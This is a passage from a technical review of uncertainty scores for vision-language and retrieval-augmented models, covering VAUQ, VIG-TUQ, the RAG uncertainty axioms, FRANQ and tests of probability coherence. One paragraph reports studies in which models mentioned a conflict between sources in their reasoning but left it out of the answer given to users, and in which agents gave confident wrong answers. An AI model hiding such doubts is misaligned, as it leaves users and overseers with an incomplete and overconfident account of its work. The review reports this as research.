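UMPIRE still has the highest AUROC with noise, but it loses 0.072, about the same as EigenScore's 0.068. Semantic entropy loses the least and length-normalised entropy the most.

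Lau and colleagues also report that noise raised UMPIRE's average score by 497.6% and EigenScore's by 1.1%, which they take as further evidence that EigenScore is insensitive to the picture. But a percentage change is only meaningful for a quantity with a natural zero. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, so its rises of 21% with noise and 35% with a black picture are meaningful.

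EigenScore is the logarithm of a determinant and has no natural zero, so the percentage change between two scores depends on the units of the activation vectors. Changing those units would add the same constant to every score, leaving the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged. If the constant were 7.5, the averages would be −0.108 and −0.023, and the change of 0.085 would be a rise of 79%. If the constant were 7.6, the same change would be a rise of more than 1,000%.

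The lowest possible EigenScore is arbitrary too, because it depends on the jitter, a small number that programs add to the matrix to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Chen and colleagues used a jitter of 0.001, but Lau and colleagues found that EigenScore worked better with 0.00000001. If all the sampled answers had identical vectors, the score would be −6.9 with the first value and −18.4 with the second.

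UMPIRE's percentage is large partly because its average starts close to zero. The term that measures the spread of the answers is also the logarithm of a determinant, and it is almost always negative, while the term that measures the model's doubt is positive. Lau and colleagues weight the doubt term so that both terms have the same typical size on a sample of unlabelled questions. The two therefore roughly cancel on a typical question, and almost any rise is large relative to what remains.

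A fair comparison would divide the change in each score's average by that score's standard deviation across the clear pictures. One could also count how often a question gets a higher score with the noisy picture than with the clear one, where 50% would mean no sensitivity. Neither result depends on the score's units or on where its zero is. UMPIRE may well be more sensitive than EigenScore by these measures, but the averages alone can't show whether it is.

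### Ordinary and counterfactual pictures

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger test, in which the picture is clear but contradicts what the model would expect from language. It draws on ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture fits the answer a person could guess from the question alone. The other two are counterfactual, so the guess is wrong and the right answer has to come from the picture. Park and colleagues used one ordinary and one counterfactual picture per question, for 600 cases, and had GPT-5 compare the model's answers with the reference answers.

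All four scores tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B (length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy, EigenScore and stated confidence) did much worse on the counterfactual pictures. Length-normalised entropy lost 40.9% of its performance and EigenScore lost 26.0%, apparently relative to their AUROC on ordinary pictures. In a separate analysis, the AUROC of entropy was 0.832 on the ordinary pictures and 0.484 on the counterfactual ones.

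An AUROC of 0.484 is slightly worse than guessing, and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was 0.445. A language prior can explain this. On a counterfactual picture, the answer the prior favors is wrong, but the model gives it readily. The model may be less sure of the right answer because it goes against the prior, so low entropy can then indicate an error.

Length-normalised entropy therefore did well in the removal test but badly on the counterfactual pictures, where EigenScore lost less despite hardly responding to removal. Lau and colleagues averaged length-normalised entropy over fifty sampled answers, while Park and colleagues computed it from the probabilities at each step of a single answer. Both versions rely on token probabilities, though, so a score's dependence on the picture gives little assurance that it will detect answers that come from a language prior.

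### Measuring how much the picture helps

VAUQ, the score that Park and colleagues propose, starts from the idea that a picture should make the model less uncertain if the model is using it. They take the model's answer and compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step, averaged over the answer. They do this once with the picture and once without it. The difference is the image-information score:

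image information = entropy without the picture − entropy with the picture

Removing the whole picture also removes the background, which may affect the entropy for irrelevant reasons, so the final version hides only the parts that seem to matter most. The model processes a picture as a grid of patches. As it writes each token, it gives every patch an attention weight, which sets how much the patch contributes to the next step of the computation. Park and colleagues add up each patch's weights from the network's middle and later layers over the whole answer, then hide the patches with the highest totals. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP, they hide 60% of the patches.

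masked image information = entropy with the masked picture − entropy with the whole picture

They then subtract this from the ordinary entropy, after multiplying it by an adjustable weight α:

VAUQ = entropy with the whole picture − α × masked image information

Substituting the definition of masked image information gives:

VAUQ = (1 + α) × entropy with the whole picture − α × entropy with the masked picture

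The score is therefore low only when the model is confident in its answer with the picture and much less confident without the picture's important parts. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical answers about the blue orange, with α = 0.6, the value used for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP.

| Answer | Entropy, whole picture | Entropy, masked picture | Masked image information | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
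| "Orange", from language alone (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Blue", with the model unsure once the fruit is hidden (right) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| "Blue", with the model sure of "orange" once the fruit is hidden (right) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Entropy alone would rank the second answer as more doubtful than the first. VAUQ puts them in the right order.

The third row shows a weakness of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability but not which answer it favours. If the model is sure of "blue" when the fruit is visible and equally sure of "orange" when it is hidden, the image information is zero, even though the picture has completely determined the answer. This is most likely when the language prior is strong, which is the situation VAUQ is meant to handle.

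VAUQ can be negative, so it is not a probability. Park and colleagues evaluate it only on ranking, so their results don't show whether it is risk-linear or calibrated.

### How well VAUQ ranks answers

Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other scores on four models, using ViLP and three other benchmarks. MMVet has 218 questions that test a mixture of skills. VisualCoT has boxes marking the part of each picture that contains the evidence. CVBench has multiple-choice questions about counting, position and depth. Each cell gives VAUQ's AUROC, followed by that of the best other score.

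| Model | ViLP | MMVet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.770 / 0.637 | 0.815 / 0.823 | 0.778 / 0.751 | 0.732 / 0.711 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.695 / 0.635 | 0.886 / 0.864 | 0.802 / 0.777 | 0.683 / 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.641 / 0.613 | 0.783 / 0.766 | 0.680 / 0.650 | 0.698 / 0.697 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.652 / 0.674 | 0.758 / 0.757 | 0.772 / 0.745 | 0.747 / 0.737 |

VAUQ comes first in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but its only large leads are on ViLP with the two LLaVA models. Semantic entropy is second there, scoring 0.637 with the smaller LLaVA. With InternVL3.5-8B, VAUQ ranks below VL-Uncertainty on ViLP. VL-Uncertainty alters the picture and the question in ways that should not affect the answer and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Three of VAUQ's leads are below 0.005, too small to mean much.

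VAUQ takes much less compute than its main alternatives because it doesn't sample additional answers. On ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty.

Park and colleagues describe the lead of 0.133 over semantic entropy as a gain in counterfactual scenarios, but it covers both kinds of picture. They also report the two kinds separately:

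| Score | LLaVA, ordinary | LLaVA, counterfactual | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Masked image information | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ (both combined) | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

Image information works better alone than combined with entropy on counterfactual pictures, but it adds almost nothing to entropy on ordinary ones. VAUQ is therefore a compromise for a user who doesn't know which kind of picture will come next.

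The overall figures for ViLP, 0.770 for LLaVA and 0.641 for Qwen, are exactly the averages of the two VAUQ figures for each model. This suggests that Park and colleagues computed an AUROC for each kind of picture and then averaged them. Such an average doesn't reflect how answers about ordinary pictures score relative to answers about counterfactual ones, which matters to a user who applies a single threshold to both. If wrong answers about counterfactual pictures tend to score no higher than right answers about ordinary ones, an AUROC over all 600 cases would be lower than the average.

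The AUROC depends somewhat on which part of the picture is hidden. On VisualCoT with LLaVA, it was 0.733 when random parts were hidden, 0.752 for the whole picture, 0.778 for the most attended patches, and 0.786 for the evidence inside the marked boxes. Hiding the most attended patches therefore works nearly as well as hiding the marked evidence. The order was the same for Qwen and InternVL. One of Park and colleagues' examples shows that attention can miss part of the evidence when a picture contains several prominent objects.

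### Weighting words by their dependence on the picture

In a long answer, most words have little to do with the picture. Hoche and colleagues' score, VIG-TUQ, gives more weight to the words that depend on it. They compute the entropy at each token and multiply it by a weight with two parts. The first part is how much the next-token probabilities change when they remove the picture, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The second is the share of attention that goes to the picture. They scale each part so that it sums to one over the answer:

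VIG-TUQ = sum over tokens of (a × change weight + b × attention weight) × entropy

The numbers *a* and *b* are adjustable. Suppose an answer has four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2. The plain average is 0.375. If the last token is a colour word with 70% of the weight and the others have 10% each, the weighted average is 0.87, of which the colour word contributes 0.84.

The divergence detects the case that image information misses, when the model is sure of "blue" with the picture and equally sure of "orange" without it. But VIG-TUQ uses the divergence only to distribute weight among the tokens of one answer, which helps to find the words whose uncertainty matters. If the answer is a single token, that token has all the weight, and the score is its entropy multiplied by a constant. For a longer answer, the score can't exceed *a* + *b* times the highest entropy of any token.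 A model that is sure of every word will therefore get a low score even if it made no use of the picture.

Hoche and colleagues tested it on seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs:

| Test set | Plain token entropy | VIG-TUQ | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA (outside knowledge) | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.649 |
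| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.652 |
| AdVQA (adversarial questions) | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.632 |

The gains over plain entropy are modest but occur on every test set. VIG-TUQ roughly matches semantic entropy and takes 1.37 seconds per question, including generating the answer, while semantic entropy takes 4.69. Kernel language entropy, a sampling-based score that needs more computation, did better than VIG-TUQ on three of the four sets.

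This study did not include UMPIRE, and its figures can't be compared with those of Lau and colleagues. With LLaVA-1.5-13B on AdVQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.695 in this study and 0.759 in theirs. The two studies used different questions from the dataset and labelled answers differently, among other things.

### Using the picture and using it correctly

All these methods assume that answers which depend on the picture are more likely to be right. Hoche and colleagues found some support for this on OKVQA. In the seven models they tested, removing the picture changed the internal activations more for right answers than for wrong ones. But the difference between confident and unconfident answers was generally slightly larger. Dependence on the picture may therefore be more closely related to the model's confidence than to whether its answer is right. If so, some of the information it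 adds to an uncertainty score is already in the token probabilities.

The amount of attention a model gives to the picture is by itself a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. SVAR, one of the scores Park and colleagues compared, treats more attention to the picture as a sign of a reliable answer. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.506 on ViLP, which is no better than guessing, and 0.293 on MMVet, where answers with more attention to the picture were more often wrong. Hard questions might both draw more attention and cause more errors, but Park and colleagues did not examine the reason.

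A model can also focus on the right part of an image and misread it. Suppose it counts seven apples in a picture of six. Hiding the apples would make it much less sure of the number, so the image information would be high, and VAUQ would lower the uncertainty of a wrong answer. Park and colleagues show a case where the model attended to the relevant region and still answered wrongly. Image information can help detect answers that don't depend on the picture, but for errors of counting or reading, VAUQ has to rely on the model's own entropy.

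### When the question needs no picture

Some questions have the same answer whatever the picture shows. For example, a user might upload a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and ask for the capital of France. A model's confidence in the answer "Paris" should be the same with or without the photograph, so the image information is zero even though the answer is right.

This puts such answers at a disadvantage against answers that depend on the picture. Suppose the model's entropy for "Paris" is 0.2 with or without the photograph, and its entropy for the wrong number of apples is 0.5 with the whole picture and 1.3 with the apples hidden. With α = 0.6, VAUQ is 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.02 for the wrong number of apples. A user who relied on VAUQ would reject the right answer first, whereas plain entropy would rank the two correctly.

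The removal test has a related problem. If many of the answers don't depend on the picture, removing it will have little effect even on a fully coherent score. The fall in AUROC depends on the questions as well as the score, so no particular size of fall counts as a pass.

Park and colleagues deal with this by choosing α and the share of hidden patches separately for each model and test set, using a held-out sample. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best α was 2.0 on CVBench, where nearly everything depends on the picture, but only 0.1 on MMVet and VisualCoT. They call VAUQ training-free. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but choosing these settings by AUROC requires labelled answers. Hoche and colleagues also tune their weights on labelled examples, although one setting per model kept most of the gain across their four test sets.

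The exact settings may not matter much. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, settings chosen on MMVet gave an AUROC of 0.723 on CVBench, compared with 0.732 for settings chosen on CVBench. But one α for a whole test set can't suit both the question about the apples and the one about the capital of France. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings can vary between questions, and leave choosing them for each question to future work. Until someone solves this, VAUQ is better suited to applications where every question is about the picture, such as counting stock on a shelf, than to a general assistant whose users sometimes attach a photograph the answer doesn't depend on.

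## Coherence with retrieved text

A score should reflect how well an answer fits any retrieved documents, just as it should with pictures. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called a retriever fetches documents from a collection such as Wikipedia and places them before the question in the model's input. The model can then draw on both the documents and what it learned in training, and the two may disagree.

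*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms for uncertainty scores in retrieval-augmented generation. Each axiom compares the scores of a model's two answers to the same question, one given without a document and one given with it. In the paper's example, the model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium, and the document gives the correct name, Old Trafford.

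| Case | Answer without the document | Answer with the document | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| Contradicted | Wembley Stadium | Wembley Stadium | Rise |
| Improved | Wembley Stadium | Old Trafford | Fall |
| Worsened | Old Trafford | Wembley Stadium | Rise |
| Irrelevant | Any answer | The same answer | Stay about the same |

The example of an irrelevant document pairs the same document about the stadium with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The axioms don't cover some cases, such as when a model replaces one wrong answer with another.

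### Two ways to check the axioms

Soudani and colleagues tested seven scores on about 3,000 questions from each of three sets: NQ-open (real Google searches), TriviaQA, and PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things. Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, answered the questions. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, Contriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning, and BM25 with a second model that reorders its results. The researchers also tried a document that contained the answer and a random one.

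The known answers were first used to decide which axiom applies to a question. An unchanged answer counts as supported if it matches the reference and as contradicted if it doesn't. This method ignores what the document says. If the retrieved page doesn't name the stadium, it doesn't contradict "Wembley", so the score need not rise.

The other method doesn't require known answers. It uses a classifier to label the document as entailing the answer, contradicting it or neutral. But Soudani and colleagues merged "neutral" with "entails", so a document unrelated to the answer can count as support.

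The classifier is a better guide to contradiction than the known-answer method because it at least examines the document. None of the seven scores rose significantly for the Llama 2 answers that the classifier labelled as contradicted, on any question set or with any of the three reported document sources. The scores' main failure therefore doesn't depend on the weakness of the known-answer method.

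### How often the scores pass

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each score moved in the required direction, for Llama 2 with documents from Contriever. The cases come from known answers, and each range covers the three question sets. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers. The sum of eigenvalues estimates how many different meanings the sampled answers contain, and eccentricity measures how far those answers lie from their common centre.

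| Score | Supported | Contradicted | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 46–66 | 42–48 | 70–88 | 38–67 |
| Semantic entropy | 50–77 | 32–36 | 85–94 | 29–55 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 37–65 | 7–24 | 86–93 | 21–39 |
| Eccentricity | 34–61 | 7–14 | 74–87 | 18–31 |

Soudani and colleagues conclude that existing scores satisfy only two of the five axioms, those for supported and improved answers. Both require the score to fall, so a score that fell whenever the input included a document, whatever its content, would always pass them. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a score responds to the document's content. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy fell for 50% of supported answers, but it fell or stayed level for 64% of contradicted answers.

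The low pass rates for supported answers may partly reflect ties. The sum of eigenvalues has its minimum, 1, when all ten sampled answers mean the same thing. If a model was already fully consistent without the document, adding the document can't lower the score, so the score fails the axiom.

Soudani and colleagues also report that adding any document, even a random one, tends to lower the scores. On PopQA, Llama 2's average semantic entropy was 4.86 without a document, 4.37 with a random one and 3.19 with one that contained the answer. However, the prompt used with a document also required an answer of at most ten tokens, which could have made the samples more alike. When a random document left the answer unchanged, average semantic entropy rose slightly on all three question sets, so the overall fall on PopQA must come from questions on which the random document changed the answer.

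The test for the irrelevant case is poor. A score passes if its average doesn't change by a statistically significant amount, but significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the change. Llama 2's predictive entropy on PopQA failed when its average rose from 0.897 to 0.909, while Mistral's eccentricity on the same set passed when its average rose from 0.059 to 0.362. A better test would set a maximum acceptable change in advance.

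### Which axioms test coherence

The axioms for improved and worsened answers follow from the requirement that every wrong answer have a higher score than every right one, whatever the inputs. Soudani and colleagues call this requirement a lemma but don't prove it. It restates their working hypothesis that uncertainty is a proxy for correctness, and it is equivalent to an AUROC of 1.

The results show that these two axioms are close to ordinary discrimination. Scores generally fall, which raises the pass rate for improved answers and lowers it for worsened ones, so averaging the two rates largely cancels the effect. For predictive entropy, the averages on the three question sets are 64%, 69% and 63%, close to its AUROCs of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.62 with the same documents.

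The other three axioms cover the supported, contradicted and irrelevant cases, in which the answer stays the same. Its correctness is therefore unchanged, and only the document can justify a change in the score. AUROC may not detect violations of these axioms. If a document halved every score, the contradicted axiom would fail on every question, but the order of the answers given with documents would be unchanged. This would matter to a system that retrieves documents for only some questions and applies one threshold to all its answers.

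### The correction function

Soudani and colleagues use the axioms to derive a correction that multiplies the score of an answer given with a document:

corrected score = (k4 − α) × score

α = k1 × (similarity of the two answers) + k2 × (support for the old answer) + k3 × (support for the new answer)

The similarity and support values run from 0 to 1. The best version measures support with MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against documents. A search for values that would both satisfy the axioms and raise AUROC, using 300 labelled questions per set, gave k1 = 0.05, k2 = 0.05, k3 = 0.90 and k4 = 1.20.

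With full support or none, the function multiplies the score by 0.20 for a supported answer, 0.30 for an improved one, and 1.15 for a contradicted or worsened one. The 15% increase is often too small to satisfy the axiom. If a contradicted answer's score fell from 4 to 3 when the document was added, the correction would raise it only to 3.45, still below the original 4. An unchanged answer with an irrelevant document also has no support, so its score rises by 15% when it should stay the same. Soudani and colleagues did not test the axiom for irrelevant documents after correction.

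The correction nevertheless improves ranking in most cases. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy with documents from Contriever:

| Model | NQ-open, before / after | TriviaQA, before / after | PopQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.675 / 0.759 | 0.734 / 0.798 | 0.638 / 0.725 |
| Mistral | 0.657 / 0.697 | 0.788 / 0.777 | 0.685 / 0.701 |

They take such gains as evidence for the axioms, since pass rates generally rose along with AUROC. But on NQ-open, Llama 2's AUROC rose by 0.084 while semantic entropy's pass rate for contradicted answers fell from 34% to 33%. Support for the new answer has 90% of the weight in α, so much of the gain may come from checking the answer against the document. Comparing the corrected scores with MiniCheck alone would show how much the rest of the correction contributes.

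### When the document may be false

The axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself about the question. Under that assumption, a perfect check of the answer against the document would be enough whenever the document settles the question, and the model's own knowledge would matter only when the document doesn't settle it.

Suppose instead that the document wrongly names Wembley and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. The two ways of checking the axioms now give opposite results. Compared with the known answer, the new answer is worse, so the score should rise. But the classifier finds that the document contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, so the change counts as an improvement and the score should fall.

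Probability theory shows how a score should change when nobody knows whether the document is true. Suppose that only these two stadiums are possible, the model's own knowledge gives Old Trafford an 80% chance, and documents of this kind name the right one 90% of the time. Wembley, which the document names, then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and Old Trafford 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so Wembley has a 69% chance. The model should switch to Wembley, but its risk of error rises from 20% to 31%. Switching would lower the risk only if such documents were right more than about 94% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, the model should keep Old Trafford, with a 27% risk.

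A score therefore needs to weigh the model's own belief against the reliability of the document. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this by separating two properties of a claim: whether the documents support it and whether it is true. Their score, FRANQ, estimates:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(not supported) × P(true if not supported)

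Soudani and colleagues assume the document is true, which amounts to setting P(true if supported) to 1. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the effect of errors in documents by having GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages with plausible mistakes, such as altered dates or places. In a separate test, they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 is a random order) for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of short questions.

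| Score | Ordinary passages | Half unrelated | Half with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the documents alone | 0.207 | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| Model's probability for the answer without documents | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.478 |

When the documents contained planted errors, checking the answer against them was no better than chance, while the model's own knowledge became much more useful. FRANQ did best in all three conditions, but its lead over semantic entropy is small. It also needs labelled answers for its scaling. With planted errors, the best way to estimate P(true if supported) was different from the usual one, and a user would have to know in advance that the documents were unreliable to choose that method.

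Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, propose a simpler rule for stated confidence. If any passage supports a wrong answer, the model should give the same answer and confidence as it would without documents. This conflicts with the contradicted axiom, which calls for more doubt about an unchanged answer. The rule protects a model that already knows the answer, but one that doesn't would lose the benefit of any true passage retrieved with the false one. Liu and colleagues agree with Soudani and colleagues that irrelevant passages should have no effect.

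Models follow neither rule without special training. When Liu and colleagues added two false passages to a true one, the stated confidence of two 8-billion-parameter models stayed about the same, although their calibration and AUROC got worse. Adding irrelevant passages raised their stated confidence.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) examines questions that three models mostly answered correctly until they received a misleading document. The models' uncertainty was generally lower for their new, wrong answers than for the earlier, correct ones. This is less surprising given that the prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied document, since a model can have low uncertainty about what a document claims whether or not the claim is true. The comparison also used only the most confident tokens in each answer, which could hide uncertainty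 about the word that mattered.

These results are a problem for methods that use uncertainty to detect conflict. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) treats a rise in entropy after retrieval as a possible sign that the retrieved text disagrees with the model's own knowledge. If entropy often falls when a document misleads the model, this method will miss some of the most harmful conflicts. *ERA* (2026) instead estimates what the model's knowledge supports and what the documents support separately, then computes a conflict score from the two estimates. A system can then distinguish disagreement between strong sources from a lack of evidence.

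### Judging sources and reporting conflict

Weighing a document also requires judging how reliable its source is. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and things, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Most preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a weak source could reverse the preference. A second copy of the same claim adds no independent evidence, so an uncertainty score should not fall just because a passage appears twice.

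Contradictory documents also break the assumption that the input is consistent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models favoured evidence that came earlier in the input. An easy test of a score would be to shuffle the documents and see whether it changes, since their order seldom affects what is true. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) assigns higher uncertainty when a conflict between sources is unresolved, and this uncertainty determines whether the system answers, explains the disagreement or abstains.

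False documents still mislead newer models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, on questions that all five could reliably answer on their own. On all but one of the question sets, the models usually adopted a wrong answer when given a document that argued for it. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those were much more likely to keep the right answer.

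Gemini and the two open models in the study noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents, which search and use tools over many steps. The agents often noticed a conflict early, but in several configurations their wrong final answers mentioned no remaining doubt. An uncertainty score computed only from the final answer would miss conflicts that the model had already written down.

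## Coherence with the laws of probability

Probability coherence means that a model's confidences on related questions could all come from one probability distribution. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks a claim and gives a probability of 0.7 that the evidence supports it and 0.6 that the evidence doesn't. Either number might be well calibrated across many cases, but exactly one of the statements is true, so no probability distribution could produce both numbers. AUROC and ECE can't detect this contradiction because they compare each confidence only with a correctness label.

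### Why confidences should obey the probability laws

The usual reason is the Dutch book argument, which treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 should be willing to pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. At the prices set by the system above, one ticket on each statement would cost $1.30 in total and pay back $1, whichever statement was true. A set of bets that is certain to lose money is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all.

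Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the size of the certain loss in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked models how likely a stock's next daily return, in units of its standard deviation, was to fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. A trader could buy the first two tickets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit staked across the three bets.

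Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate, which matters even for a model that never bets. Li and colleagues note that some coherent set of forecasts always scores better than an incoherent one under a proper scoring rule. Replacing 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is supported, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it isn't.

Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

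### Four laws and how to test them

Matta and colleagues test several of these laws on language models. Two of their tests use two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" The first step is to name the director, Steven Spielberg, and the second is to say where he was born.

| Law | Test | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences in rival answers sum to one | Add the confidences in all the different answers the model gave, and measure the distance from 1 | 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA |
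| Confidence in a two-step question equals the product of its steps | Multiply the confidence in the right first answer by the confidence in the second step, and compare the result with the confidence in the whole question | Two-step questions from MuSiQue |
| An easier, implied question gets at least as much confidence | Count how often the whole question gets more confidence than the second step alone | The same |
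| Rewording changes nothing | Compare the confidences for two wordings of a question | 1,500 facts from ParaRel |

The researchers give the model the right answer to the first step before it does the second. They also check whether the model assigns the same confidence to different wordings of the same answer.

In their main experiments, they drew 16 samples per question at temperature 0.5 from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They compared stated confidence with logit-based confidence and agreement among samples. Logit-based confidence is the probability the model gives to "True", relative to "False", when asked whether an answer is right. Agreement among samples is the share of the 16 samples that had the same meaning as the answer.

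| Result | Stated | Logit-based | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average distance from the product | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The agreement score violated the implication law on 31.0% of questions and shifted by an average of 0.163 when the wording changed. For the other scores, Matta and colleagues report violation rates as low as 4.9% and average shifts as low as 0.025.

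### Passing a test without merit

Agreement always satisfies the sum law because the shares of the 16 samples add up to 1. Stated confidence fails it badly because the model states a confidence near 1 for whatever answer it has just given. If it gives six different answers in 16 samples and states a confidence of 1 for each, the confidences sum to 6, which is 5 away from 1. The average distance observed is also about 5.

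Part of this failure may arise because the model states its confidence after reading its own answer, which differs from sample to sample. The laws of probability apply to confidences that rest on the same information. Matta and colleagues reply that separate conversations don't exempt anyone from the laws. They are right about facts in the world, but a reasoner with limited time may also learn from a line of argument, and each conversation may contain a different one.

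The same near-certainty makes stated confidence look good on the other tests. If every confidence is close to 1, the product law holds because 1 × 1 = 1, no question gets noticeably more confidence than one it implies, and rewording a question barely changes its confidence. Matta and colleagues therefore discount these results. Uninformative scores can also pass without being extreme. Li and colleagues point out that when exactly one of three labels applies, a system could answer 1/3 for every label and 2/3 for every "not this label". These answers would satisfy every law in their tests without indicating which label applies.

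### Whether the violations lie in the model's beliefs

When agreement violates a law of probability, the sampling frequencies don't fit a single probability distribution. Concluding that the model's beliefs are incoherent requires assuming that the frequencies express those beliefs, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. They acknowledge that a violation may occur because this assumption is false, and they propose blaming the beliefs only when a score passes the rewording tests but fails the others. Agreement failed one of the rewording tests, so by their criterion the 31% doesn't justify their description of the violations as failures of the model.

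Temperature gives a reason to doubt that the frequencies of a model's answers equal its beliefs. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives one-word answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Asked "Is it C?", it answers "yes" with probability 0.4, so the two probabilities agree. At temperature 0.5, the probability of answering C rises to 0.47, while the probability of answering "yes" falls to 0.31. Lowering the temperature has made the frequencies incoherent without changing the model. The effect is more complicated if the model reasons before answering, but the frequencies at 0.5 and at 1 can't both equal the model's beliefs unless they are the same.

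The two-step tests can also make coherent beliefs look incoherent, because they supply the right first answer even to a model that believes a different one. Suppose a model is 90% sure that George Lucas directed *Jaws* and 90% sure that Lucas was born in Modesto. Its confidence in "Modesto" for the whole question should be at least 0.81. If it is then told that the director is Spielberg, it may have only 40% confidence in its best guess at a birthplace. This counts as a violation because 0.81 exceeds 0.40. The product law also appears to fail by 0.77, since a model that gave Spielberg the remaining 10% would have a product of only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Yet the model's beliefs are coherent, because its confidence in "Modesto" depends on Lucas having directed the film and implies nothing about where Spielberg was born. Some of the 31% may be cases like this, and restricting the test to questions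 on which the model gets the first step right would remove most of them.

Chance also causes violations, and Matta and colleagues don't estimate how many to expect from it. If the true confidence were 0.8 for both the whole question and the implied one, 16 samples of each would show a violation 41% of the time. If the implied question's true confidence were 0.9, they would show one 14% of the time. Chance would also make confidence estimates from two sets of 16 samples differ by 0.14 on average when the true confidence is 0.5, and by about 0.08 when it is 0.9. The observed shift of 0.163 under rewording is therefore partly noise, which could be measured by asking each question twice in the same words.

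Li and colleagues measured this kind of noise when they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between repeated calls would produce.

Their results for a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, depended heavily on how they obtained the confidences. The two confidences added up to 0.74 on average when they used the probability of the first word, "yes" or "no", and to 1.05 when the model stated its probabilities in writing. One set of beliefs can't give totals both below and above 1 on the same pairs, so the method must cause at least part of the error.

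*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that researchers should credit a model with beliefs only if it meets several conditions, including accuracy, coherence and use of the beliefs, rather than on the basis of a single verbal report.

### Results on other models

Matta and colleagues repeated their tests on nine more models, with up to 200 questions per test. For the five models with results, agreement broke the implication law on 14% to 40% of questions. But the reported margins of error imply that each percentage is based on only 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models.

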